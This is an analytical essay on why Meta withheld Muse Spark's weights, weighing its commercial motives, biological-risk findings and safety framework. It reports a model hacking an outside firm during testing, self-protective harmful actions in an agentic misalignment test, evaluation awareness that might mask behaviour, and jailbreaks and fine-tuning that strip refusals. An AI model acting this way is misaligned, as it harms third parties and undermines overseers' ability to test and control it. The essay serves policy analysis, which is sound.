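The claim that Meta acted for profit comes mainly from outside observers. Siegler thinks Meta wants to depend less on advertising, and sees the paid service as a first step towards renting out computing as Amazon and Google do. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta can fund its models from advertising, while some of its rivals depend on revenue from theirs. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 API pricing squeezes OpenAI and Anthropic* predicts that those rivals will suffer. These readings are compatible if Meta plans to use low prices to gain market share now and profit from it later.

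However, if Meta mostly wanted to hurt competitors that charge for their models, releasing weights for free would have cost it less. A business that downloads a model covers the computing costs or pays a host to run it, whereas Meta bears part of the cost when a business uses its service at a subsidised price.

A closed service gives Meta access to its customers' data. By August 2026 Meta was offering a "contributor" version of Muse Spark at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, according to eesel's *Meta Muse Spark 1.2 pricing* (2026). LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* warns users that, in exchange, Meta may train on their prompts and the model's answers. The programming job that costs $9.25 at the standard price costs $0.60 on these terms, so Meta gives up $8.65 of the list price for permission to train on the data. The investor Tunguz compares this exchange to free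 software funded by advertising. Meta gets no such data from people who run a downloaded model on their own machines. This may be the best commercial reason to keep a model closed, because it holds even if Meta makes no profit on access. However, the offer came months after the April launch, so it can't show what Meta intended then.

### Advertising still pays the bills

Freedom Bunker gives Meta's "other revenue" for the third quarter of 2026 as $1.10 billion, up 59% from a year earlier. This category includes WhatsApp's tools for businesses. Even if all of the growth came from selling access to models, it would be about $0.4 billion, roughly 1% of what Meta spent on data centres and equipment in the same quarter.

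Meta makes money from AI through advertising. It told investors that its AI was already producing "substantial incremental advertising revenue" and that its investments in MSL would take longer to pay off. According to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, the company credited its advertising models and AI-based understanding of users with an 8.3% increase in clicks on Facebook ads. In an early Instagram trial, using language models to work out people's preferences raised one measure of advertising results by 1%.

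Meta could keep most of these gains even if it published Muse Spark, because a competitor who downloaded the weights would not get Facebook's users, their data or the system that chooses their ads. Publishing the weights would be a greater risk to Meta's agent, also called Muse, because a competitor could use them to build a similar one. Meta launched the agent in September, and it had 10 million users in the United States and Canada by late October.

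The agent also gives Meta a reason to want outside help. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said that expanding the service would take "significant investment" because it uses so much computing, and that she expected its efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year. Thousands of outside engineers working on the same model might help make it more efficient, as Zuckerberg used to argue.

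Meta had other commercial reasons to open models in 2026. In July, on the day Meta began charging, Wang said that an open version of Muse Spark was in development. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) describes the eventual release as an attempt to strengthen Meta's position against Chinese makers of open-weight models, and Financial Express suggested that Meta was using open weights to attract developers.

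Commercial interest could therefore have led Meta to release its models openly or to keep them closed. It explains the closure of Muse Spark only if we also assume that Meta wanted to keep its best model for itself and its customers and use older ones to win over developers. In April, Meta had launched only one Muse model, so under this plan it had no older one to give away. By the time it published Muse Spark Open, it had a stronger model, Muse Wonder.

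## The view that safety required it

A licence can protect Meta's prices, because companies that sell access to other developers' models don't want Meta to sue them. It won't stop someone who downloads a model to help make a weapon. If Meta was worried about that kind of misuse, it had to withhold the weights. Meta didn't give this reason when it launched Muse Spark in April 2026, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, gave it eight weeks later.

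### Why a mistaken release costs more as models improve

Making a biological weapon takes skills that are hard to learn from books. Language models and open biological tools can help an inexperienced person search the literature, reason through a protocol and work out why a step failed, which used to take decades of practice. Harvard's Belfer Center considers this the most immediate danger of misuse. Dwarkesh Patel raised the same worry in 2024 with his smallpox example.

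The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that dozens of experts said AI had meaningfully raised the risk from biological weapons by enlarging the pool of people who could cause harm. The world has seen a few dozen fairly small biological attacks since 1970, and most experts think a major catastrophe remains unlikely, but an effective weapon could kill millions.

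Suppose Meta finishes testing a model and is 95% sure that it can't give serious help with a weapon. If Meta is wrong, suppose an outside researcher discovers the ability a month after release. If the model is closed, Meta fixes it and the danger has lasted one month. If people have the weights and keep using them for three years, the danger lasts three years. Suppose instead that Meta holds back a harmless model for six months of extra tests. Researchers and small companies lose six months, which is a real loss, but then they get the model. I made up these numbers, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on them, because Meta can still release a model it has held back but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

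This was already true of the first LLaMA, but the senators who complained about it in 2023 were worried that it would write a note asking someone for money while pretending to be their son. Newer models can find a flaw in a company's systems and exploit it with little supervision, so one person with enough rented computers could attack many targets at once. A mistaken release now does more damage in each month that nobody can correct it than it would have in 2023.

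Keeping the weights private also lets a developer watch for misuse. Someone planning an attack might ask thirty questions over a month, each of which looks like coursework. The developer can review the account as a whole, screen the answers with a second model, and ban the user. If the user runs the model on his own computer, nobody else sees the questions. The Centre for Future Generations argues in *Beyond the binary* that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

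The safety argument for withholding Muse Spark is weaker if people can already download an equally capable model, because the danger of releasing it depends on how much it would have added to what attackers already had. An attacker could have used DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K2.6, which beat Muse Spark on most benchmarks. General benchmarks don't settle the question, though, because Muse Spark came first on a difficult health test and may have been unusually good at biology.

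After Anthropic announced that one of its models had triggered a new level of biological risk, Lawfare, a site about law and national security, published a related argument. The article predicted that many other developers would soon follow, because the methods for training such a system were accessible and well understood, and that without legal requirements nobody could count on them to be as careful. On this view, one company's caution mostly delays the danger, and how useful the delay is depends on whether governments and laboratories use it to prepare.

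Instead of withholding weights, developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, as Zuckerberg had suggested in 2024. OpenAI did this for the open-weight model it released in August 2025. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had built for GPT-4o. But developers have to filter the data before the model learns from it, and removing biology might have made Muse Spark worse at medicine, which Meta advertised as one of its strengths. If Meta discovered the problem after training had begun, keeping the model closed would have been quicker than starting again.

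### Wang's explanation

At a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco on 4 June 2026, Wang said that a company launching a model in a product has "a lot of ways to mitigate some of these risks", and that "it's much harder to do that when you open-source the model." Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026) reports that Muse Spark set off internal alerts during development, including some about biology. Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* quotes Wang telling Bloomberg that the model triggered "some high risk areas in the course of early training, particularly around bio risk".

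Financial Express' *Alexandr Wang says Meta will offer AI health* reports that Wang did not describe the hazards but assured the audience that Meta had dealt with them before launch. It also says that the findings led directly to the decision not to release the weights. Wang is a little less definite in the remarks these outlets quote. He compares the difficulty of mitigating risks in a product and in an open model, but he doesn't say who decided to keep Muse Spark closed, when, or whether there were other reasons. Observer writes that the shift "also reflects safety concerns", which allows for other reasons.

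The explanation is worth taking seriously because it is specific and Wang did not invent it for the conference. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), dated 28 April, had already concluded that the company's safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", a much narrower claim than that the model was safe for anyone to download.

The timing is harder to reconcile with this view. People at Meta reportedly hoped to release the model before the end of 2025, so "early training" may well mean that autumn, before the safety tests one would expect just ahead of a launch. If so, the biological findings could have come before the December reports that the model might be closed. But they can't explain the talks about a closed model in July 2025, before Muse Spark existed. The most likely explanation is that Meta was already considering a closed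 model for other reasons when the findings gave it a strong additional reason.

Wang also conceded that Muse Spark was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models". If that model was too dangerous to open, a stronger one from Meta should be too, unless Meta had found a better way to make it safe. Observer reports that Meta was still developing models it considered safe to release, but what Wang would count as safe remained unclear. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open the weights.

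### The break-in during a test

On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had put on sale the month before. Irregular, an outside firm that ran the test, had mistakenly left the model with internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Meta learned of this only when Irregular told it. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar breaches in the previous two weeks. Irregular said the Meta case did not involve "a sandbox escape" (breaking out of a sealed environment to get online) "or a sophisticated cyber action".

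Keeping the weights closed did not prevent this accident, which happened in Meta's own testing programme. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning how Meta contains its models, detects unusual behaviour as it happens, and authorises "reduced safety guardrails" during evaluations.

Developers switch off some of a model's safeguards in tests to find out the worst it can do, and anyone who has the weights can keep the model in much the same condition permanently. The break-in therefore gives some idea of what a downloaded copy of Muse Spark 1.1 could do with an internet connection and an instruction to attack. Meta had already acknowledged in July, in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), that it could not rule out "high risk" cyber capabilities in the model without safeguards.

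By Wang's reasoning, the incident should have made Meta more reluctant to release weights. Five days later, Meta announced that it would open a version of the next model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. Meta may have had safeguards in mind that would still work once the weights were public, but the announcement makes it harder to believe that cyber risk was the reason the weights had stayed closed.

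The US government was not pushing Meta towards caution about open weights either. It was preparing a voluntary testing scheme for advanced models, but officials told developers that the scheme would not cover open-weight ones, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Open-weight models would therefore get less official scrutiny than closed ones, even though developers cannot withdraw them after release.

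### The delay Zuckerberg described in September

On 15 September, during a public argument about whether AI laboratories should slow down, Zuckerberg wrote on X that "Meta delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security." He said Meta had not called on everyone else to do the same first. A Telugu news report, ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), reproduces his post in English.

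The outlet's English version, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), calls Muse an advanced AI model. Zuckerberg more likely meant the personal agent of that name, which Meta had launched earlier that month. Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet* describes it as an agent "with its own computer that works for you around the clock". Software that acts on a person's behalf all day needs careful security whether or not anyone can download the model behind it. If Zuckerberg's account is right, Meta's willingness to delay the launch by several months for safety is evidence of its sincerity in general, but it has little to do with why Meta withheld weights.

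Zuckerberg also argued in the post that laboratories have a strong incentive to prevent harm because they face significant liability. This incentive is probably weaker for open weights. A victim would struggle to show that an attack came from a modified copy of a Meta model on a stranger's computer, and Meta could reply that somebody else had removed the model's safeguards.

### Zuckerberg's case against restriction

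A month before that post, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg had argued that spreading AI widely is safer than restricting it because safety depends on a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he wrote, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he thinks courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the same tool, they could use it to strengthen their own systems.

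For this to work, defenders must have an advantage over attackers when both have the same model. Zuckerberg's main reason for thinking they do, as in his 2024 letter, is that they have more computing power. Suppose a bank runs a thousand copies of a model to look for flaws in its software, and a criminal gang runs ten. The bank will probably find most of the flaws first, and unlike the gang, it can fix them. Zuckerberg adds that defenders will sometimes also have more advanced models, and that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people inspect it. He also mentions that Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, relied on open models to patch its vulnerabilities.

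The example works less well for a small town's water company, which may never run the model at all. Zuckerberg partly allowed for this by proposing that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of new models and lend it engineers, so that it can start securing critical infrastructure before training ends. He also accepted that the government might need "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. That is an argument for giving defenders a head start, which a developer can't do if it publishes the weights on the first day.

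In Axios' *Zuckerberg*, however, Zuckerberg said he was "more worried about centralization" than about misuse or the other specific risks people were discussing. In the essay he wrote that restricting what individuals can do leads towards unchecked centralisation, especially if other countries restrict less. He thought the most dangerous scenario for human control of AI was leading laboratories training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves", however they justified it.

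Some people who worry a great deal about AI catastrophe see safety benefits in open weights. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that most deaths from AI will probably come from extremely powerful future systems, so a release's effect on those risks can easily outweigh its other effects. It also argues that open weights can reduce these larger risks, all else equal. Suppose releasing a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths. If the release also lowers the chance of a takeover that kills eight billion by one in a million, it prevents 8,000 expected deaths. Nobody can estimate either probability that finely, so any conclusion will depend heavily on guesses about the larger risk.

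Critics objected to the essay for different reasons. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit. He pointed to the recent break-ins and asked what made Meta think that anyone could control something far smarter. He wants governments to help bring about a pause in advanced AI development, so his objection applies to closed models as much as to open ones. It also undermines Zuckerberg's examples, because if people can't control their agents, giving everyone an agent spreads power among the agents and makes people no safer.

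Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, thought Zuckerberg was right about open source. He said shared access would help protect voting and benefits systems from AI-assisted hacking. But he didn't trust Meta to provide balance, since only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems, even fully open ones.

### What he concedes about biology

Zuckerberg is more hesitant about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that the subject calls for "additional humility", because there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a serious problem, which he thinks may be because it is less profitable than cybercrime. He wants laboratories to keep reducing these risks in their models, and governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster. He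 wrote that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge.

This is a fuller answer than Zuckerberg gave Patel in 2024, but he doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. Waiting for the first harmful example before adjusting strategy is a much better policy for a closed model than for an open one, because Meta can't take back weights it has already released.

The decades without a serious attack are also weaker evidence than he suggests. There may have been none partly because few people had the skills, and the Belfer Center worries that models now supply them. Defending against biological attacks is also harder than defending software. A company can sometimes patch its software in a day, but a new vaccine must be developed, tested and manufactured before millions of people can take it. This is why Zuckerberg's preference for controlling materials makes sense,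 but those controls have gaps. The Star notes that companies sell synthetic DNA and RNA directly to consumers, and that scientists can divide sensitive work among private laboratories.

Wang's account of Muse Spark implies a stricter policy than Zuckerberg's essay. Wang described withholding weights because of warnings during training, before anyone had used the model to cause harm. Zuckerberg treats actual harm as the reason to change course, although he wants laboratories to reduce the risks beforehand.

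### Whether the memo and the essay fit together

In his July 2025 memo, Zuckerberg promised to be careful about what Meta open-sourced, and in his essay a year later he warned against restriction. These positions are compatible if people get access to AI through Meta's products and Meta releases the weights when it thinks they are safe. Most of the essay fits this reading. Everyone could have a superintelligent lawyer, for example, without downloading a model. Zuckerberg's plans for spreading AI consist mainly of free versions, low prices and enough computing power to serve billions of people, and he promised only to release "some" open models.

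But Meta stays in control when it offers a model only as a product. It can change what the model will do, raise the price or close a user's account. If the danger is that a few companies hold too much power, access through Meta's servers only partly removes it. Zuckerberg hopes that several laboratories with different values will check one another, which would help. Still, downloaded weights are the only form of access that a supplier can't withdraw, which is also why releasing them is dangerous.

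He also promised a private mode in which even Meta could not see what people ask their agents. This is hard to reconcile with Wang's reason for preferring a product, that it gives Meta more ways to reduce the risks. Meta could still build refusals and automatic filters into a private service, and could fix a flaw once someone reported it. But it could no longer review a suspicious account or notice a pattern in someone's questions. Making its agents more private would therefore reduce the safety Meta gains by keeping the weights.

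Zuckerberg and Wang also differ on why Meta had stopped releasing models. Zuckerberg wrote that it would resume "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", which suggests that Meta had paused while it set up the new organisation. He did not mention the biological warnings. Both accounts could be true if the new division needed time to learn how to make an open release safe, but neither man said so in these statements.

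The essay includes one safeguard missing from the memo. Zuckerberg wrote that he should not be the sole decision-maker, and that Meta was giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. With written criteria, Meta could be careful about releasing weights without deciding each case on whatever grounds suited it at the time. Outsiders could check this only if they could read the criteria and the test results.

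## Did Meta's safety framework require closed weights?

Meta has published rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to launch, and a long report on how Muse Spark did under them. These documents show whether Meta could have released the weights without breaking those rules, so this is the easiest part of the dispute to check. They can't show why Wang or Zuckerberg wanted a closed model.

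### The rules of February 2025

Meta adopted its first safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), on 3 February 2025, two months before it launched Llama 4. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta starts from an outcome it wants to prevent, such as unskilled people acquiring a known biological weapon. It then describes ways people might cause that outcome, which it calls threat scenarios, and tests whether a model has the abilities those scenarios require. The results determine the model's risk rating.

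Meta rated a model *critical* if a threat scenario could not happen without it and Meta had no way to reduce the risk. Meta would stop developing such a model. It rated a model *high* if the model gave significant help towards a scenario but not enough to carry it out. Meta would not release a model with this rating, and would restrict access to a core research team and add safeguards until the risk was moderate. If a model gave no significant help, Meta rated it *moderate* and could release it.

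Meta defined "release" broadly enough to include putting a model into its own products. Taken literally, this meant that a high-risk rating kept a model out of WhatsApp as well as off download sites, so the rating gave Meta no reason to launch a model and withhold only the weights. But the framework was inconsistent. Elsewhere in it, Meta said it would not release a high-risk model "externally", and it promised to test each model with its planned form of release in mind. Meta could therefore judge a model safe enough for a product but too risky to offer for download, though it did not say this explicitly.

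Meta also wrote that, in line with these rules, "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem".

### Whether a threshold blocked Behemoth

Behemoth, the Llama 4 model that Meta announced in April 2025 and never released, is the only flagship whose release these first rules might have blocked, but no public document shows that they did. Meta has not published a risk rating for Behemoth, and it said it held the model back because training was unfinished.

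The lack of a published rating is weak evidence, because the 2025 framework did not require Meta to publish one. The press reports of May 2025 are more informative, because they describe doubts about the model's quality. If Meta had rated the model high-risk, its staff would have been discussing safeguards. A secret safety finding is possible, but Behemoth's history can be explained without one.

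### What Meta changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the rules, is dated 7 April 2026, the day before Muse Spark came out.

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical rating | Stop development | Develop only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
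| High rating | Do not release. Add safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate rating | Release | Deploy |
| What makes a model high-risk | It gives significant help towards a threat scenario | Its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
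| Kinds of deployment | Closed, limited, full | Internal, limited, controlled, closed, open |
| Who approves | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer, supported by the Director of Alignment and Risk |

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. The company thinks many of the resulting disasters would be hard to foresee, so it tests for the failure of two specific controls: people's ability to evaluate a model before deploying it and to monitor it afterwards.

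Meta replaced "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" one day before launching Muse Spark, which it had rated high risk before safeguards. The timing looks bad, but the old rules probably wouldn't have stopped the launch. Besides barring the release of a high-risk model, they called for reducing its risk to moderate, presumably so that Meta could then release it. They also applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available, and by Wang's own account Muse Spark did not. Under the new version, Meta also compares a model with its own earlier ones, so the rules clearly cover Muse Spark.

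Meta also dropped the framework's sentence about intending to continue open releases. The framework still describes sharing weights as good for transparency, provided that releases follow its processes. The edit is small, but it is one of the few changes to Meta's written policy on open models, and it counts against the company's claim that its position had not changed.

Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also runs the division that builds the models. Employees who think the division has broken the rules can report it confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises not to retaliate. But under the framework, every such report goes to Wang, among others.

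### Stricter tests for downloadable weights

Version 2 applies the same ratings and consequences to every kind of deployment. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a post published on the day Muse Spark launched, says the standards apply to open models, closed models and models available through a controlled API. Meta's testing of the safeguards differs by type of deployment.

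For a closed model, Meta assumes a skilled attacker who can send the model any message, including the most effective known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). For an open release, it assumes the attacker can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further. Meta promises that before it publishes weights, it will fine-tune the model on the dangerous subjects itself to estimate how capable an attacker could make it. For cyberattacks, it would test both the original model and the fine-tuned one.

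The same model could meet the standard as a product and miss it by a long way as a download. In a hypothetical test, testers send a model 1,000 dangerous questions about pathogens. The model's training makes it refuse 900, and a filter on Meta's servers blocks 80 of the remaining answers, so the product stops 98%. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get the filter, so they receive 100 answers instead of 20. If they then fine-tune the model to stop refusing, they may receive nearly all 1,000.

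Whether the framework requires closed weights therefore depends largely on the model's risk rating *before* safeguards. If that rating is moderate, Meta considers the model safe for broad deployment as far as these dangers are concerned, so the framework can't be the reason it withheld the weights. Meta may still withhold them for other reasons, because the framework never requires it to publish anything. If a model is high-risk and becomes acceptable only because of safeguards on Meta's servers, the framework allows a closed launch but not an open one, unless Meta has other safeguards that still work after further training.

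Meta also has to update its published safety report promptly when it deploys a model in a way that gives users more freedom. Meta's example is moving from a closed deployment to an open release, so passing the tests as a closed model isn't enough for an open release.

### Muse Spark's ratings

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives a rating in each area.

| Danger | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Main reason for the final rating |
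|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High | Moderate or lower | Refusals, monitoring and other safeguards in Meta AI |
| Cyberattacks | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | The model was not capable enough |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | The model could not do enough on its own or reliably evade monitoring |

Only chemical and biological risk, the area Wang later mentioned, could have required closed weights.

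Meta used several tests of laboratory knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, Muse Spark, Meta's first closed flagship, scored 49.7%. That was about the same as GPT-5.4 and well above Meta's baseline for human experts. It was also much higher than the 26.1% scored by Llama 4 Maverick, the last flagship Meta released for anyone to download. The two models were much closer on WMDP-Bio, a test of textbook knowledge, where Muse Spark scored 88.4% and Maverick 85.9%. Meta concluded that current models have largely saturated such tests.

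Making a weapon takes more than answering virology questions, so Meta worked with a contractor called Faculty and other experts to identify steps that usually defeat real attackers. They turned these into 44 tasks covering chemical agents, biological agents and practical matters such as planning. Meta ran a version of Muse Spark with most of its safety training left out, used a jailbreak to get past the remaining refusals, and asked for complete procedures. It scored the answers against experts' marking schemes. An answer with at least half the points was "possibly enabling", and one with 70% was "likely enabling".

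Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 practical ones. A separate group of consultants read some of the answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers if Meta added no safeguards. Meta therefore rated the model high because it could not rule out a substantial contribution to an attack. That standard is cautious, and meeting it is far from proof that Muse Spark could guide a novice through making a weapon.

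The scores are rough because experts disagreed about how to design and mark the tasks. Muse Spark was also tested without internet access or other tools, so Meta regards its results as a lower bound on what a full product could do.

Meta had also tried to keep some dangerous material out of Muse Spark by filtering its training data. It listed this among its protections in its launch-day post but did not describe what it had removed. The model still reached the high rating.

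The findings support part of Wang's account. Meta tested versions of Muse Spark at regular intervals during training, so it could have seen warnings about biology long before launch, although the report doesn't date the first warning.

### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Muse Spark was much weaker at hacking. On Cybench, where a model must break into systems to find hidden text, it solved 65.4% of the puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. It completed 70% of isolated hacking tasks, but none of ten attacks that required moving through several machines. Meta based its rating only on these limits, not on the model's refusals.

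So, based on the evidence Meta published, its concern about cyberattacks can't explain why it closed the model in April. That concern became a better reason in July, when Meta reported that it could not rule out high cyber risk from Muse Spark 1.1 before safeguards were applied.

The results on loss of control were less reassuring than the rating. The Agentic Misalignment test gives a model a job in a fictional situation where it might harm people to protect itself or its goals. Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. Meta's framework, dated the day before launch, gives 50% as an example of the highest rate Meta would accept on what seems to be the same test. That limit applies only to models that reach certain levels of ability, and Meta judged that Muse Spark was not capable enough to pose a serious loss-of-control danger.

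Meta also points out that the test was not yet relevant to Meta AI, because the assistant could not act on people's behalf in the way the test assumes. That is a fair answer for a closed product, but it would not have applied to an open release, because anyone who downloaded the weights could have connected the model to email, a browser and a company's files the same day.

### What the outside testers found

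Apollo Research, a firm that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, tested Muse Spark independently and found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen. The model often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

Meta followed up and found signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities or affected the launch decision. Muse Spark voiced suspicion in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% from Meta's internal ones. Muse Spark's main results on biology are probably sound, since it almost never voiced suspicion in Meta's own tests of dangerous abilities. Meta concedes that these tests could not detect a model capable of faking believable scores.

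Another outside group tried to jailbreak the model by hand and found a few methods that worked. Meta blocked most of them in Meta AI before launch.

### Where the safeguards were

Meta's evidence that it had dealt with the biological risk is mainly that Meta AI refuses harmful requests. On BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous pathogens and techniques, Meta AI refused 98.0% of the harmful requests. It still refused more than 90% under each of the five jailbreaks Meta tried. Both results are well above the framework's examples of acceptable scores, which are 80% without jailbreaks and 40% with standard ones.

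But Meta measured this on the whole product, including its instructions to the model and its filters, and did not publish a BioTIER score for the model alone. Its other safeguards were systems for deterring people who repeatedly try to misuse Meta AI and for spotting suspicious patterns over time. These work only if Meta runs the model.

Some of the protection was probably built into the weights. In a test of jailbreaks for hacking requests, attackers succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark alone and 8.2% of the time against the Meta AI product, so the product's extra defences added little. If refusals in biology worked the same way, a downloaded copy would have refused most of the same questions until somebody fine-tuned it to answer them.

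Meta did not test how much fine-tuning that would take because, in its report's words, "we assume a threat model of a user without access to model weights". Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help a well-funded group develop a new kind of biological weapon, because the model had no general API at the time. The framework would have required Meta to consider hostile fine-tuning before an open release, and the wider access would presumably have triggered the postponed assessment too.

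The documents therefore support the view that publishing Muse Spark's weights in April 2026 would have broken Meta's own framework. Meta had rated the model high before safeguards and lowered that rating largely because of protections that ran on its own servers. It had no evidence that the remaining protections would still work after further training.

This doesn't show that the framework is why Meta closed the model. Meta chooses its tests based on how it plans to deploy a model, and it planned Muse Spark as a closed product. It never ran the tests for an open release, so failing them can't be why it closed the model. The published reports are consistent with two explanations. Early warnings about biology may have led Meta to plan a closed product, as Wang implied, or Meta may have already wanted a closed product and then tested the one it had planned.

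### Whether attackers would have gained anything

Meta's own results also weaken the case that keeping Muse Spark's weights private prevented much harm. Meta gave the same 44 tasks to three unnamed open-weight models. The best of them reached at least "possibly enabling" on 8 of the chemical tasks (two fewer than Muse Spark), 9 of the biological tasks (one more) and 12 of the practical tasks (the same number). With so few tasks, the two models are hard to tell apart. The comparison is also flawed because Meta used the best open-weight model to grade all the answers, including that model's own.

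An attacker who couldn't get Muse Spark's weights could therefore have downloaded something about as useful. It is unclear whether this should matter under Meta's rules. The 2025 framework covered only disasters that people could not already cause with "existing tools and resources". Version 2 added "but without access to general-purpose AI", so the framework no longer excludes a danger just because someone else's model has already created it. But version 2 also describes experiments that compare people using a new model with people who have "existing AI models". Meta could have cited the added phrase to justify withholding Muse Spark's weights, or the experiments to justify releasing them.

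There is a reasonable case for the stricter reading, because if every developer excuses its own release by pointing to the last one, nobody is responsible for the total risk. But a company that follows the stricter rule alone mostly just gives up the benefits of an open release, because attackers can use a competitor's model instead.

### The later Muse models and the board

Muse Spark 1.1 raised more concern about cyberattacks than the original Muse Spark had. But Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the original model's risk ratings still apply in a mode where several copies of it work on a problem together.

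Muse Glimmer, the series of smaller models whose weights Meta released in August, may not have fallen under the framework at all. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) describes Muse Spark 1.2 as more powerful. Version 2 applies to models that are likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than Meta's existing ones, or at least as advanced as one that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. It also applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. A small model distilled from Muse Spark might meet none of these conditions, in which case Meta could publish it without rating it.

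Muse Spark Open is harder to reconcile with the April documents. It is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which was presumably at least as capable as the original, so Meta would have needed safeguards that work without its servers. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training because open weights "carry their own considerations". It also said the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the third name Meta has used in under two years.

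Further training can usually remove extra safety training, though Meta may have found a way to make it last. Meta may also have decided that the model added too little to what attackers could already download, or changed the rule when it renamed the framework. The announcement does not list the thresholds or mention tests with hostile fine-tuning. Meta put detailed results in the model's documentation and promised a full evaluation report "soon", so people could download the weights before that report was available.

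By then Meta had also announced a bigger role for its board. Under version 2, the directors had only general oversight of whether the company followed its rules, and Wang approved deployments. In his August essay, published by Meta, Zuckerberg promised that the board would approve the release criteria and review each model, and he urged other laboratories to do something similar.

This would at least mean that someone other than Wang checks his division's work. But Zuckerberg didn't say whether the board reviews models before or after release, or whether it can stop a release. With open weights, a review after release is nearly useless. Zuckerberg also acknowledged that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", so directors who blocked a model he wanted to release would be opposing the man who effectively decides whether they keep their seats. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open, two months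 later, doesn't mention the board.

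## What Meta's later releases show about its reasons

Between August and November 2026, Meta published the weights of two Muse models and kept others closed, including its strongest and the one it called its smallest. Each explanation of the retreat implies something different about which models Meta would open, how long it would wait, what it would change before release and what licence it would use. The releases are therefore a way to test these explanations without relying on what Meta's executives said.

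### What to expect from each explanation

| If the reason was | Models Meta would open | Delay | Changes before release | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unchanged policy of default openness | The flagship, unless Meta had a particular reason against it | Little or none | None, unless a particular danger called for them | Much like Llama's |
| Llama 4's failure | The flagship, once it compared well with rivals | Until Meta caught up | None | Much like Llama's |
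| Commerce | Models that earn little | Until Meta has something better to sell | None | Limits on reselling access |
| Safety | Models that add little danger | As long as testing takes | Safeguards that work without Meta's servers | Rules against misuse, but no limits on revenue |

The table omits the spokesperson's weaker version of the unchanged policy, "a mix of open and closed models", because any set of releases with at least one of each would fit it.

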